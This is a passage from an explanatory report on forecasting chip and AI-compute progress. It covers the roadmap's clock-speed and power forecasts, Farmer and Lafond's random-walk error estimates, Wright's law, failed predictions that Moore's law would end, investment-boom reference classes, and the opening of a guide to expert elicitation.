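Kahng's *Lithography-Induced Limits to Scaling of Design Quality* describes growth in clock speed falling from 41% a year to 17% and then 8%. The 41% is the older trend, a doubling every two years. Neither the 1999 nor the 2001 forecast is that steep, and the fastest growth in the 2001 figures is 38%, from 2001 to 2002. Kahng gives a reason for each slowdown. Growth of 41% ended when designers could no longer gain much by dividing the work into shorter steps, leaving only the 17% a year that came from faster transistors. That rate ended when chips reached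 the power limit, about 150 watts for a desktop computer. The 8% rate ended because even faster transistors would have leaked too much current. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2011 Edition Executive Summary* then lowered the forecast to 4%.

Kahng, who helped write the roadmap, also concludes that it predicted processor clock speeds well. That can only be true of its later revisions, and even the last one was too optimistic. It projected growth of 4% a year from 5.5 GHz, which would have given 8.5 GHz in 2024. Intel's fastest desktop chip that year reached 6.2 GHz in short bursts.

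### Dennard scaling and the missing limit

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described how to shrink a transistor without making the chip hotter. Their rule, now known as Dennard scaling, is to reduce the voltage in step with the dimensions. If the share of transistors that switch at each tick of the clock stays the same, the power a chip uses for switching grows as follows:

*power per area ∝ transistors per area × capacitance per transistor × voltage² × clock speed*

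With dimensions 30% smaller in each generation, the rule keeps the heat from each square millimetre about constant. But the industry had not followed it. Allan, Edenfeld and colleagues (2002), in *2001 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*, note that voltage had fallen more slowly than the rule requires, and that clock speeds had risen faster:

| Change per generation | Dennard scaling | Actual trend before 2001 |
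|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | 2 | 2 |
| Capacitance per transistor | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Clock speed | 1.4 | 2 |
| Power per area | about 1 | about 2 |

Power per area was therefore doubling with each generation. Five more generations, from 130 nm in 2001 to the 22 nm planned for 2016, would have multiplied it by about 30.

Varying the inputs to the clock forecast would not have revealed the heat limit. Suppose a forecaster in 2001 accepted the roadmap's 5.2 GHz for 2005 and expected transistors to get 14% to 20% faster each year after that. Their forecast for 2013 would have been 15 to 22 GHz. To get 5.5 GHz, they would have had to assume growth of 0.8% a year, and nothing in the record of transistor speeds suggested that. The roadmap's 2007 edition kept its 17% target for transistors but lowered clock growth to 8%, because a chip that used the transistors' full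 speed would overheat.

The 2001 edition did have a power limit, but in a different table. It allowed high-performance chips 130 watts in 2001 and 251 watts in 2013. Anyone could have checked the clock forecast against that limit. Between those years the roadmap expected 16 times as many transistors per chip (a doubling every three years), a half-pitch that shrank from 150 to 32 nm, and a voltage that fell from 1.1 to 0.5 V. If capacitance shrinks in proportion to the half-pitch, the growth in power is:

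*16 (transistors) × 0.21 (capacitance) × 0.21 (voltage²) × 11.5 (clock speed) ≈ 8.1*

The limit allowed growth by a factor of only 1.9, so the clock forecast exceeded the limit by a factor of more than four. A power of 251 watts implies a clock speed of 4.6 GHz in 2013, which is far closer to what happened.

Contributors to the roadmap knew about the conflict. Allan and colleagues wrote that processors designed with existing techniques would exceed the power limits of their packages by more than 25 times at the end of the roadmap. Yet the editions up to 2005 attributed the expected slowdown in clock growth to other factors, such as the shortest pulse a clock can produce. The roadmap did not add maximum allowable power to these reasons until 2007. The division of labour may have contributed to the delay. According to the *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics*, the design group was responsible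 for clock speed and the transistor device group for voltage, while both shared responsibility for power.

### Leakage and the FinFET

Voltage stopped falling because of leakage, which depends on the threshold, the gate voltage below which a transistor is off:

*leakage ∝ 10^(−threshold voltage ÷ swing)*

The swing is the change in gate voltage that changes the current tenfold. In an ordinary transistor at room temperature, it is at least about 60 millivolts (mV). Chips that run at lower voltages need lower thresholds to stay fast, but lowering the threshold increases leakage. With a swing of 100 mV, lowering it from 300 to 200 mV increases leakage tenfold. Dennard and colleagues pointed out in 1974 that this leakage current doesn't shrink with the transistor. A second kind of leakage appeared when the insulating layer under the gate became thinner than about 2 nm and electrons began to tunnel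 through it.

In the early 2000s many engineers extended these trends and expected leakage to overtake switching as the main use of power. Their physics was correct, but their forecasts assumed that transistor design and materials would stay the same. In a flat transistor, the gate controls the channel (the path the current takes) only from above. In a FinFET, the channel stands up like a fin and the gate wraps around three sides of it, which gives the gate better control and lowers the swing. With a threshold of 300 mV, reducing the swing from 100 to 70 mV cuts leakage by a factor of about 19.

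The 2001 ITRS already named the FinFET and said that manufacturers might need such a design by about 2007. Intel announced production in 2011, later than the 2001 edition suggested but four to five years ahead of the dates in the 2011 edition. A new insulating material for the gate had a similar history. The 2001 edition projected that manufacturers would need it around 2005, probably first in low-power chips for portable devices. Intel introduced it in 2007, in processors for PCs and servers. A forecaster could therefore have known about both remedies and still been wrong about when they would arrive and in which products.

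Adding every proposed remedy to a model would make its forecasts too optimistic. The 2011 edition forecast that factories would start production on silicon wafers 450 mm across in 2015 or 2016, which would have lowered the cost of each chip, but chipmakers still use 300 mm wafers.

The FinFET also didn't bring back Dennard scaling. The 2001 edition projected that high-performance chips would run at 0.6 V by 2010, while the 2011 edition projected that they would go below 0.6 V by 2025. Leakage became manageable partly because designers gave up most of the planned reduction in voltage, which kept clock speeds down. Both sets of forecasts therefore concerned the same physics, but the clock forecast didn't account for the leakage that comes with lower voltages, and the leakage forecasts left out what engineers could do to limit it.

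### When another route replaces a smaller pitch

IEEE's International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), which succeeded the ITRS, moved its projected date for an 8 nm half-pitch from 2028 to 2033. The delay alone doesn't show whether scaling has stalled because finer wires are too hard or too expensive to make, or whether manufacturers found cheaper ways to improve their chips and no longer needed finer wires so soon.

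Flash memory, the storage in phones and solid-state drives, is one such case. The 2011 ITRS projected that its half-pitch would shrink to 8 nm by 2022, and that manufacturers would start stacking memory cells in 2016, with 8 layers at first and 128 by 2026. Samsung began selling 24-layer memory in 2013, and the industry reached 128 layers by 2020. The 2013 ITRS already included two scenarios. Flat memory would shrink from 18 nm to 12 nm by 2022, while stacked memory would shrink from 64 nm to only 26 nm, and capacity could double every two years in either scenario.

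If a cell's area is proportional to the square of its half-pitch, stacked memory at 64 nm needs about 13 layers to match the density of flat memory at 18 nm, and each further layer increases its density beyond that. A forecaster who tracked only the half-pitch would have concluded that flash memory had regressed while its capacity was growing fast.

Processor designers also have substitutes for shrinking transistors. Chips normally carry power and signals through wires on the same side of the silicon. Backside power delivery moves the power wires to the other side, which frees space for signals and lets designers pack circuits more tightly at the same pitch. Intel uses it in its 18A process, and TSMC has announced it for A16, with a density gain of up to 10%. Advanced packaging joins several pieces of silicon into one product. Nvidia's Blackwell chips consist of two large pieces, which doubles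 the number of transistors per package without shrinking them.

An assessor can choose between the two readings by checking whether the quantity that the smaller pitch should have improved is still on trend. Transistor density is not, since the rise noted in Veedrac's review is only about 8% a year, compared with 41% under Moore's law. Memory cells on processors have done no better. TSMC's main "3 nm" process used cells as large as those of its "5 nm" process. In 2025 TSMC and Intel both reported about 38 megabits per square millimetre for their newest processes, TSMC's "2 nm" and Intel's 18A. Of the two, only Intel's has backside power delivery, so that remedy gave Intel no visible lead in memory density.

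The evidence favours the first reading for density and the second for the peak speed of AI chips, which has kept growing about 1.6× a year. But the substitutes have drawbacks. Nvidia's Rubin can use more than three times as much power as the H100, so part of its extra speed comes from extra electricity. A forecaster who includes packaging as a remedy should also account for power constraints.

Pitch was an unreliable guide to density even before the IRDS changed its date. According to the 2013 ITRS, the transistor density of products had grown only 1.6× per generation since 2007, although the finer pitches would have allowed 2×. Over five generations, density would grow about 10× instead of 32×. Correcting one omission can also change the forecast for a different quantity. *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers*, which dates the gap from 2008, finds that the industry's power problem is 20%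 harder under the corrected models than the 2011 edition had predicted.

### A roadmap is partly a target

Semiconductor roadmaps tell suppliers and researchers what the industry will need, so their numbers are partly goals. The 2001 ITRS challenged engineers to develop the capabilities needed to stay on Moore's law, and it marked a number in red if nobody knew how to manufacture what it required. It warned that it would be "a serious mistake" to treat every number as sure to come true. Some red numbers, it explained, would never come true, because a work-around would make them irrelevant or because progress would end. The IRDS delay could have either explanation.

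The roadmap's goals were deliberately ambitious. For the 2000 update, its committee built the tables on the most optimistic of three scenarios. In 2001 it set ambitious overall targets to counter the specialist groups' tendency to be too cautious. According to the 2011 edition, companies tried to reach the targets ahead of schedule to lead the industry, which quickly made parts of the roadmap obsolete.

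A roadmap's record therefore means something different from an ordinary forecast's. The industry coordinated its research to meet the roadmap's targets, so meeting one on time is weak evidence of forecasting skill. A missed target may only show that companies chose another route.

This defence has limits. The 2001 edition also calls its tables "current best estimates" of when each technology will arrive, so readers had good reason to use them as forecasts. The clock speeds were also poor targets, because they conflicted with the power limit in the same document.

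Someone who uses a roadmap number in a forecast should also state the conditions it depends on. If a chip depends on three breakthroughs, each with an independent 70% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all three do is only 34%. The roadmap number is then closer to an optimistic case than to a median.

### How to look for missing factors

An assessor can begin by listing what the model excludes and asking which way each exclusion pushes the result. The paper by Ho and colleagues on the energy efficiency of CMOS chips states its exclusions clearly enough to do this:

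| Excluded factor | Effect on the ceiling if included | Likely size |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Lower | Small near the central estimate, up to about a factor of two at the optimistic end |
| Formats with fewer than 4 bits | Higher | Up to 16× for 1 bit, if energy grows with the square of the number of bits |
| Operation below room temperature | Higher, before counting the energy for cooling | Not estimated |
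| Reversible computing | Higher | Not estimated |

Most of these exclusions make the ceiling too low, so the true limit on computing as a whole is more likely to be above the published range than below it. The list only helps with factors someone can name, and nobody has estimated the size of two of the four here.

A second check is to build another model from different factors. For clock speed in 2013, the trend in transistors gave 19.3 GHz and the power limit gave 4.6 GHz. Suppose a forecaster considers both models equally likely and gives each a standard deviation of 0.1 orders of magnitude. The total variance has two parts:

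*total variance = average variance within the models + variance between their central estimates*

*0.107 = 0.010 + 0.097*

About 91% of the variance comes from not knowing which model is right. Each model alone would give a 90% interval of about a factor of 1.5 either way, which leaves out nearly all of the uncertainty. The average of the two results on a logarithmic scale is 9.4 GHz, which is unlikely under both models, so a forecaster should report both results and try to find out why they differ. Epoch AI's GPU forecast, which relies on core counts and process size, would benefit from a similar check against power.

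Two models can still share a mistake, and both of these clock forecasts wrongly use the roadmap's 0.5 V for 2013. At 1 V, the power limit would have allowed only 1.2 GHz. Real chips ran much faster than that, partly because designers reduced the share of transistors that switch at each tick, which the 2013 ITRS puts at 10% and falling by 5% a year. The power model left out that remedy, which made its forecast too low, while the 0.5 V made it too high. Its good result of 4.6 GHz came partly from these two errors offsetting each other.

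In the psychologist Gary Klein's "premortem", forecasters imagine that the date has passed and the forecast was badly wrong, and each writes down the most likely cause. In 2001, they could have imagined that processors in 2013 ran at 5 GHz instead of the forecast 19.3 GHz, and asked why. Many chip designers would have answered that the chips got too hot. The forecasters then choose an early sign for each cause. The 2013 forecast needed voltage to fall to 0.7 V by 2007, so chips that still ran near 1 V in 2005 would have been a warning eight years before the forecast came due.

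A premortem identifies possible causes of failure but doesn't estimate their probabilities. A vivid story can seem more likely than it is, and people from one industry tend to think of the same failures. In 2001 the contributors had described the power limit in print and still published the clock speeds, so the problem wasn't a lack of ideas. Someone therefore needs the authority to change the forecast when the check finds a conflict.

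A newly added constraint can also prove temporary. The 2007 edition based its lower clock speeds on a power limit of about 120 watts per chip, which it justified by the cost of packaging, reliability and cooling. These reasons were mostly economic, and buyers of AI chips later decided that more power was worth the cost. The H100 uses nearly six times the 120-watt limit, and Rubin uses up to 19 times. A forecaster who had treated 120 watts as a fixed physical limit would have been too pessimistic about AI chips, which get their speed from thousands of arithmetic units running in parallel at roughly 2 GHz or less.

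None of these checks can reveal a factor nobody has thought of. The forecaster can only allow for such a factor by widening the interval, and the best guide to how much wider is the size of past errors in similar forecasts.

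## Comparison with the record of past forecasts

People who plan a project usually reason from its details, so they leave out the delays and costs they can't picture. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky advised forecasters to start with a class of similar past cases, look at the spread of their outcomes, and adjust their forecast away from the average only as far as specific evidence justifies. The set of past cases is the reference class, and the method is now called reference-class forecasting.

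Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a procedure by comparing the forecast and final costs of past transport projects. In 2004 he advised the British government that rail planners should add 40% to their estimate if they could accept a 50% chance of an overrun, and 57% if they could accept only a 20% chance. A line estimated at £100 million would then get a budget of £140 million or £157 million, regardless of what its planners believed about the project.

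Unlike a reference class, a trend line uses only the history of the quantity being forecast. Extending the line gives a central forecast, but a single history shows little about how often such trends speed up or slow down. A reference class can show this because it includes the histories of other technologies. Forecasters can therefore centre a forecast on the trend and use the reference class to set the width of the uncertainty range.

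### Costs as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, use the record of past forecasts to assess uncertainty about the cost of making one unit of a product. They start from a general version of Moore's law, in which the cost of a technology falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. That percentage varies widely between technologies. Solar panels have become about 10% cheaper a year since 1980, while the price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years.

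Forecasters usually fit a straight line to the logarithm of the cost:

*log cost in year t = starting value + μ × t + noise in year t*

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change and is negative when costs fall. All logarithms here are natural ones. The noise in this equation is temporary, so after a bad year the cost returns to the line. Farmer and Lafond instead use a random walk with drift:

*log cost in year t = log cost in year t − 1 + μ + shock in year t*

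Shocks accumulate when each year's improvement starts from the previous year's cost. If a shortage leaves the cost 20% higher than expected, all later costs are 20% higher than they would otherwise have been.

To forecast, Farmer and Lafond take the latest cost and extend it by the average of the last m yearly changes. That average depends only on the first and last costs in the period. The costs in between affect the volatility, K, which is the standard deviation of the yearly changes.

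A forecast τ years ahead can be wrong because of future shocks and because the estimated drift is wrong. Each future shock has a variance of K², so τ independent shocks add up to τK². The average of m changes has a variance of K²/m, and an error in the drift repeats every year, which multiplies its variance by τ². Together they give:

*variance of the forecast error = K² × A, where A = τ + τ²/m*

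The first part of A would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The second part is larger than the first when the forecast horizon, τ, is longer than the period covered by the data, m.

Forecasters also have to estimate K, which makes the errors larger relative to the estimated volatility. With m past changes, the expected squared error rises by a factor of (m − 1) ÷ (m − 3), which is 2 for 5 changes and 1.12 for 20. The errors follow Student's t distribution, which has thicker tails than the normal distribution.

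### Transistor costs ten years ahead

Farmer and Lafond's data include 38 years of transistor costs, with a drift of −0.50 and a volatility of 0.24. A drift of −0.50 means that the cost fell by about 39% a year. Continued for ten years, it gives a median fall of e⁵, or about 148-fold. The error around that median depends on how many past changes the forecaster has:

*20 past changes: A = 10 + 100/20 = 15, and 0.24 × √15 = 0.93, a factor of 2.5*

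*5 past changes: A = 10 + 100/5 = 30, and 0.24 × √30 = 1.31, a factor of 3.7*

These errors are one standard deviation, without the Student correction. With 20 past changes, a 90% interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a 680-fold fall. The standard deviation of 0.93 equals about 1.9 years of progress at the average rate.

A fitted regression line gives a much narrower band. Suppose the costs really follow a random walk with a volatility of 0.24, and someone fits a straight line to 21 of them (20 changes). The costs will typically lie about 0.30 from the line. If the forecaster treats these gaps as temporary noise, the textbook formula gives the errors in the last column:

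| Years ahead | Median fall in cost | Error factor, random walk, m = 20 | Error factor, random walk, m = 5 | Error factor claimed by the regression line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6-fold | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 12-fold | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 148-fold | 2.5 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | 4.6 | 11 | 1.6 |

The regression band hardly widens over 20 years. It is slightly too wide for next year, because the regression line does not start from today's cost, and far too narrow for the long forecasts that hardware planners need. A good fit to past data does not rule out this problem, because a random walk with a strong drift also looks nearly straight.

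### 6,391 forecasts of the past

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from past data while hiding what came later. They gathered cost records for 66 technologies, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They then repeated the same steps for every technology and every possible starting year:

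1. Take six consecutive years of costs, which give five yearly changes.
2. Estimate the drift and volatility from those changes alone.
3. Forecast the cost in each later year on record, up to 20 years ahead.
4. Divide each error by the estimated volatility, so that errors for milk and for memory chips can be pooled.

This produced 6,391 forecasts. Their errors grew with the horizon much as A predicts, but the average squared error was about twice what the simple formula gave, so a typical error was about 1.4 times as large.

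Farmer and Lafond attribute the difference to autocorrelation, meaning that another good year tends to follow an unusually good one, so shocks cancel less often than if they were independent. They added a parameter θ that carries part of each year's shock into the next, and a value of 0.63 matched the size of the errors at nearly all horizons. With that value, the errors were also compatible with the predicted Student distribution. Without autocorrelation, statistical tests strongly rejected the model.

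Setting θ to 0.63 raises the error of a ten-year transistor forecast based on 20 past changes from a factor of 2.5 to about 3.5. Adding the Student correction widens the 90% interval, which then runs from a 17-fold fall to a 1,300-fold fall.

The value of θ is the least secure part of the method. Farmer and Lafond chose it to fit the errors it is supposed to explain, although this single number had to fit the errors at 20 forecast horizons. When they estimated θ separately for each cost series, the average was only about 0.25, and the transistor series gave 0.19. The higher value they chose may therefore be compensating for something else, such as drifts that change over time.

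The 6,391 forecasts also provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would, because forecasts from neighbouring years overlap and long records produce far more forecasts than short ones. By Farmer and Lafond's counting rule, American milk, with 79 years of data, supplies 1,270 of the forecasts, or a fifth. Farmer and Lafond dealt with the overlap by simulating artificial datasets of the same shape and comparing the real errors with the simulated ones. The overall pattern did not change when they gave each technology equal weight or randomly left out half of the technologies.

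### The 13 technologies left out

Farmer and Lafond excluded 13 technologies that had no significant improvement, including crude oil, petrol, sugar and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year in the data. Excluding them is reasonable because the study measures how predictable progress is in technologies that are improving. But Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide whether it was improving, including the years the hindcasts were supposed to treat as unknown. Someone in 1970 who expected nuclear power to become cheaper did not have the later data that led Farmer and Lafond to exclude it.

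The exclusion matters less for transistors, which have clearly improved in the past, than for a new type of hardware with three years of improvement, such as optical chips. A forecaster can't yet tell whether the new technology belongs with the 53 that improved or the 13 that were excluded, so the formula understates the likely forecast error.

For horizons beyond about 11 years, the hindcasts also tended to predict slightly faster progress than occurred, though few records are long enough to test this. Only four of the 53 technologies are computer hardware (transistors, DRAM, hard disks and laser diodes), while 39 are chemicals or metals.

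Technologies that improved faster were also more volatile. Farmer and Lafond fitted this relation across the 53:

*K = 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly rate of improvement*

The relation predicts a volatility of 0.40 for transistors, so their observed volatility of 0.24 was unusually low. It is useful when a record is too short to estimate volatility directly. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar grows 1.49× a year (1.36× to 1.66×). Compounded over five years, that gives a 7-fold improvement, with a range of 4.7 to 12.6. This range reflects only uncertainty about the past growth rate, and projecting that rate forward assumes no new shocks.

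The relation predicts a volatility of about 0.32 for a technology improving that fast. With three past changes and a five-year horizon, A is 13.3, and the 90% interval runs from almost no improvement to 51-fold. If AI chips improve as steadily, relative to their speed of improvement, as transistors did, the interval runs from 2.3-fold to 24-fold. Both intervals are rough, and the first may seem too pessimistic for chips because it allows for five years with almost no progress. Even the second is much wider than the range from the published growth rates.

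How much compute people buy depends on their budgets as well as on unit cost, so a cost forecast alone cannot predict it. Farmer and Lafond report that production seems more likely than cost to depart systematically from exponential growth. Their own extrapolation of solar energy production shows the risk. Solar had grown by 42.5% a year for three decades, and they calculated that it would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if that growth continued. They presented this as an extrapolation without error estimates, and solar is still far short of that share.

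### Wright's law

The cost of a technology may depend on how much of it companies have made instead of on the calendar. In 1936 Theodore Wright observed this in aircraft production. Wright's law holds that unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

*log cost = starting value + ω × log cumulative production*

For transistors, ω (omega) is −0.85, so each doubling of cumulative production went with a 44% fall in cost (1 − 2⁻⁰·⁸⁵).

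*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) uses the same hindcasting method to compare Wright's law with Moore's law on 51 technologies. Wright's law did only slightly better, even though its forecasts used actual future production, which no real forecaster would know.

The two laws give similar forecasts because production tends to grow exponentially. Cumulative production grows more smoothly than annual production, since adding up many years evens out the good and bad ones. If cumulative production grows by a steady percentage each year, a cost that falls by a fixed percentage each time it doubles also falls by a steady percentage each year. For transistors, the logarithm of cumulative production grew by 0.58 a year. Multiplying this by 0.85, the exponent relating cost to cumulative production, gives 0.49, almost exactly the drift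 in Moore's law.

Wright's law and Moore's law give similar forecasts only if production keeps growing at the same rate. Under Wright's law, transistor costs would fall 140-fold over ten years at the old rate of production growth, but only 12-fold if production grew half as fast. Under Moore's law, they would fall 148-fold in both cases. If Wright's law holds, a slowdown in spending on AI data centres would also slow the fall in chip costs, so a forecast that treats spending and chip costs as independent would be too confident.

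The evidence doesn't show which law to trust in that situation. Lafond and colleagues stress that it is unproven that experience lowers costs, because cheaper products also sell more. They cite research in which costs kept falling exponentially even though experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. Their sample also comes from published studies of experience curves, whose authors may have preferred products that fit the pattern. Forecasting a date with Wright's law also requires a forecast of production.

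### Predictions that Moore's law would end

The result of reference-class forecasting depends on which cases the forecaster includes, and past forecasts about chips leave a lot of room for choice. *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (2022) repeats a joke that the number of people who believe Moore's law is dead doubles every two years. *Quantum Computing's Classical Problem, Classical Computing's Quantum Problem* (2013) notes that people have predicted the law's end repeatedly since its beginning.

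Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014) collects several failed predictions about chipmaking. In 1977 and again in 1986, experts declared that optical lithography, the use of light to print circuits, was finished, but manufacturers still use it. A chart from around 2004 suggested that yield, the share of chips that work, would collapse as features shrank below 180 nm, but five generations later the 28 nm process had good yields. *Why Quantum Information Processing*, written before 2010, argued that extrapolating Moore's law would make no sense beyond 2020, when each transistor would work with a single electron. In 2020, manufacturers were selling "5 nm" chips with ordinary transistors.

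Like the forecasts that leakage would dominate power use, these predictions failed because forecasters treated the current technology as fixed. Markov gives the example of lithography, where the standard diffraction formula implies that light with a wavelength of 193 nm can't print features smaller than about 69 nm. Engineers got around this by distorting the mask, the stencil that the light shines through, so that the blurred image came out in the right shape. They used the same light down to the "14 nm" generation (a node name, not a length). Intel's Mike Mayberry said in Scientific American's *Moore's Law* that a single technology runs into limits, but that the industry had changed its technology every five to seven years for 40 years.

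Given this record, a forecaster should discount a new claim that chips will stop improving if it rests on nobody knowing how to make the next generation. According to Physics World, Gordon Moore told an interviewer that he could never see more than a couple of generations ahead before hitting a wall, but that the walls kept receding. An expert's inability to see further ahead is therefore weak evidence that progress will stop.

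The main argument against using this record is that a trend ends only once. If people predict its end every year, every prediction but the last fails, so the list of failures looks just as impressive one year before the end as it did 30 years before. The failures show little more than that the trend has lasted a long time.

Laplace's rule of succession turns that duration into a probability. If a trend has lasted n years and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it lasts k more is:

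*(n + 1) ÷ (n + k + 1)*

In 2007 Moore predicted that his law would end in 10 to 15 years, after an earlier prediction of its end had failed, according to *End of Moore's Law in 10-15 years?*, a short news item by javipas on a discussion site. The law was then 42 years old, so the rule gives a 26% chance of it ending within 15 years. This is well above the near-zero chance that a list of failed predictions seems to imply, and it is a reasonable starting point. Engineering evidence about particular obstacles should then raise or lower the estimate.

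Ultimate physical limits don't help much in predicting when Moore's law will end. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites one calculation that it can't continue past 2250 and another that it could continue for about 600 years.

The list of failures also mixes claims about different quantities, and some of those trends did end:

| Trend | What happened |
|---|---|
| Clock speed | Nearly flat since about 2004 |
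| Cost per transistor | Stopped falling in 2011, or was still falling in 2015, depending on the source |
| Transistor density | Doubling time had slipped to about two and a half years by 2015, and growth since 2021 is only about 8% a year |
| Peak speed of AI chips | Still growing about 1.6× a year |

Intel's chief executive gave the doubling time of two and a half years, as quoted in The Conversation's *Moore's Law is 50 years old but will it continue?* At that pace, the number of transistors grows 16-fold in ten years, compared with 32-fold at the old pace. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) places the start of the slowdown in density improvements at about the 14 nm node and in cost improvements at about 28 nm.

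Sources disagree about when the cost per transistor stopped falling. The magazine Asterisk, using an industry consultancy's figures, reported in 2023 that it had stopped falling in 2011 and then risen. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (2015), the lithography specialist Chris Mack wrote that the cost of each square centimetre of silicon had risen about 10% a year over the previous decade, while the area of a transistor had shrunk about 25% a year. At those rates, the cost per transistor was still falling by about 17% a year (1.10 × 0.75 = 0.825), though Mack thought it might start rising in 2015. If the cost of silicon kept rising by 10% a year while transistor density grew by only 8%, the cost per transistor would now be rising by about 2% a year.

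The claim that every prediction of the end of Moore's law was wrong usually depends on changes in what the law means. Mack describes how its meaning changed from packing more components onto a chip to making each transistor smaller and cheaper, and he expected it to change again. Forecasters who allow such changes can never record an end to the law, but holding to a single measure may lead them to record one too early.

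Selection can also make past forecasts look more accurate than they were. Moore's 1965 forecast is famous because it came close. In 1975, according to IEEE Spectrum, Intel was preparing a chip with about 32,000 components, half of what he had predicted. Mack counts five points on Moore's graph, beginning with Fairchild's first planar transistor, while the roboticist Rodney Brooks counts only four real ones. If the graph covers six yearly changes and was as volatile as Farmer and Lafond later found transistor costs to be, a typical error over ten years would have been a factor of about 3.5, so Moore did better than he could have expected by missing by a factor of about two. Few people remember optimistic forecasts that missed, such as the one Intel's Pat Gelsinger made in 2002 that processors would reach 30 GHz by 2010.

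The failed predictions are therefore a reason to doubt claims that progress must stop because today's method can't go further, but they give much less reason to doubt claims that a measured rate is slowing. Several claims of slowing were right, and such claims allow for the gradual decline that *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* compares to hitting a soft wall.

Even a correct forecast of slower chip progress can mislead about AI compute. In one scenario, Asterisk calculated that AI training compute could grow no more than 3× by 2030, because memory speed was improving much more slowly than arithmetic speed and developers would not accept much longer waits. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about ten times as much compute in 2025 as Gemini Ultra did in 2023. Asterisk's limit was conditional, and it listed ways around the problem, including better memory and algorithms that need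 less of it. But a forecaster who adopted the limit as a prediction would have made the common mistake of assuming that the technology would not change.

### Investment booms as a class for AI data centres

Most growth in AI compute comes from spending, so the history of chips may be the wrong reference class for forecasting it. Many sceptics of the data-centre build-out compare it with earlier investment booms, especially Britain's railway mania in the 1840s and the American telecoms boom of the late 1990s.

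In the 1840s, railway companies raised money for thousands of miles of new line. Their share prices fell by more than half between 1845 and 1850, and they never built about a third of the mileage that Parliament had approved at the height of the mania. In the 1990s, telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre. Many of them relied on a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than 12× a year. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, found that it was closer to doubling every year. Much of the fibre lay unused after the crash, and the industry's investment fell by roughly half within a few years.

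These booms are useful comparisons because they share the features that make AI spending hard to forecast. Companies committed money years before they knew what customers would pay, and competitors built at the same time because each feared being left behind. When lenders lost confidence, spending fell quickly. The large technology companies used to pay for data centres mostly from their own profits, which made them look safer than the railway and telecoms companies. That difference is shrinking because the combined capital spending of five of them is on course to exceed their operating cash flow.

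One objection is that people remember, and therefore pick, the booms that crashed. Few would list the spread of mobile phone networks or the cloud data centres of the 2010s, although both also took huge investments ahead of demand. Suppose a forecaster finds four comparable booms, three of which ended in a sharp fall in investment. Laplace's rule, in the form (number of collapses + 1) ÷ (number of cases + 2), gives a 67% chance of another collapse. With so few cases, a 90% interval for the underlying rate runs from 34% to 92%. The estimate also depends heavily on which cases are included, since adding two forgotten build-outs that ended without a collapse lowers it to 50%.

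AI chips also become uneconomic much sooner than rails and fibre, once newer chips do far more work for the same electricity. Railway lines and cables stayed useful for decades, so later owners could buy them cheaply and use them. After an AI crash, companies would have less lasting capacity to use. This is a reason to doubt that an AI bust would leave the same benefits behind, but it doesn't make a bust less likely.

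Demand is the strongest difference between the AI buildout and the telecoms boom, if it holds. The telecoms companies built for traffic that did not exist, whereas AI developers say they don't have enough chips to serve their current customers. But shortages are common near the peak of a boom, and part of the demand comes from AI companies that depend on investors' money.

The lessons drawn from past booms also depend on which outcome is measured. Britain's railway network more than doubled in length between 1845 and 1850, while railway shares were collapsing, because companies finished lines they had already started. People forecasting share prices would have drawn the opposite lesson from people forecasting track length. For AI compute, the relevant outcome is installed capacity.

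Installed AI capacity grew 2.6× over the past year. If sales keep growing 2.5× a year and few chips wear out, it will be 16 times today's level in three years:

*1 + 1.54 + 3.85 + 9.62 ≈ 16*

The 1 is today's stock, and the other numbers are the additions in each year. Now suppose that the boom continues for one more year, and that additions then fall by half and stay there:

*1 + 1.54 + 0.77 + 0.77 ≈ 4.1*

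Capacity still grows fourfold in the bust, but it ends up at about a quarter of the first figure, or 0.6 orders of magnitude lower. A 90% interval leaves out only 5% of the probability at its lower end. So even a forecaster who thinks the railway and telecoms comparisons are weak, and gives such a bust only a 10% chance, has to extend the interval down to about fourfold growth.

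## Asking experts for probabilities

The 10% chance of a bust in AI spending is a judgement, because there have been too few comparable booms to calculate it from. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining such judgements. It specifies who answers, what they read beforehand and how the analyst combines their answers.

### How a sound elicitation runs

Suppose a planner wants to know how much arithmetic a dollar spent on AI chips will buy at the end of 2029.

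1. **Choose the experts.** Chip designers, bulk buyers and market analysts know different things, so eight people from all three groups are more useful than 30 from one. The analyst records who gains from a high or low answer.
2. **Write an exact question.** For example: "How many dense FP16 FLOP/s per 2026 dollar will the best AI chip on sale on 31 December 2029 offer, at a reseller's price for a single unit?"
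3. **Send everyone the same evidence file.** It contains past values with their dates and sources.
4. **Collect private first estimates.** Each expert gives a 5th percentile (a value with a 5% chance of being above the truth), a 95th percentile and a median. Asking for the two ends first helps, because people who start from a best guess tend to stay too close to it.
5. **Discuss the reasons.** The experts with the highest and lowest estimates explain theirs first.
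6. **Let the experts revise in private.**
7. **Pool the answers.**

Three established protocols arrange these steps differently:

| Protocol | How experts exchange views | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | In writing and anonymously, over several rounds | Usually the median of the last round |
| SHELF (Sheffield Elicitation Framework) | In a meeting with a trained facilitator | One distribution that the group agrees on |
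| IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) | In open discussion between two private estimates | An average of the second estimates |

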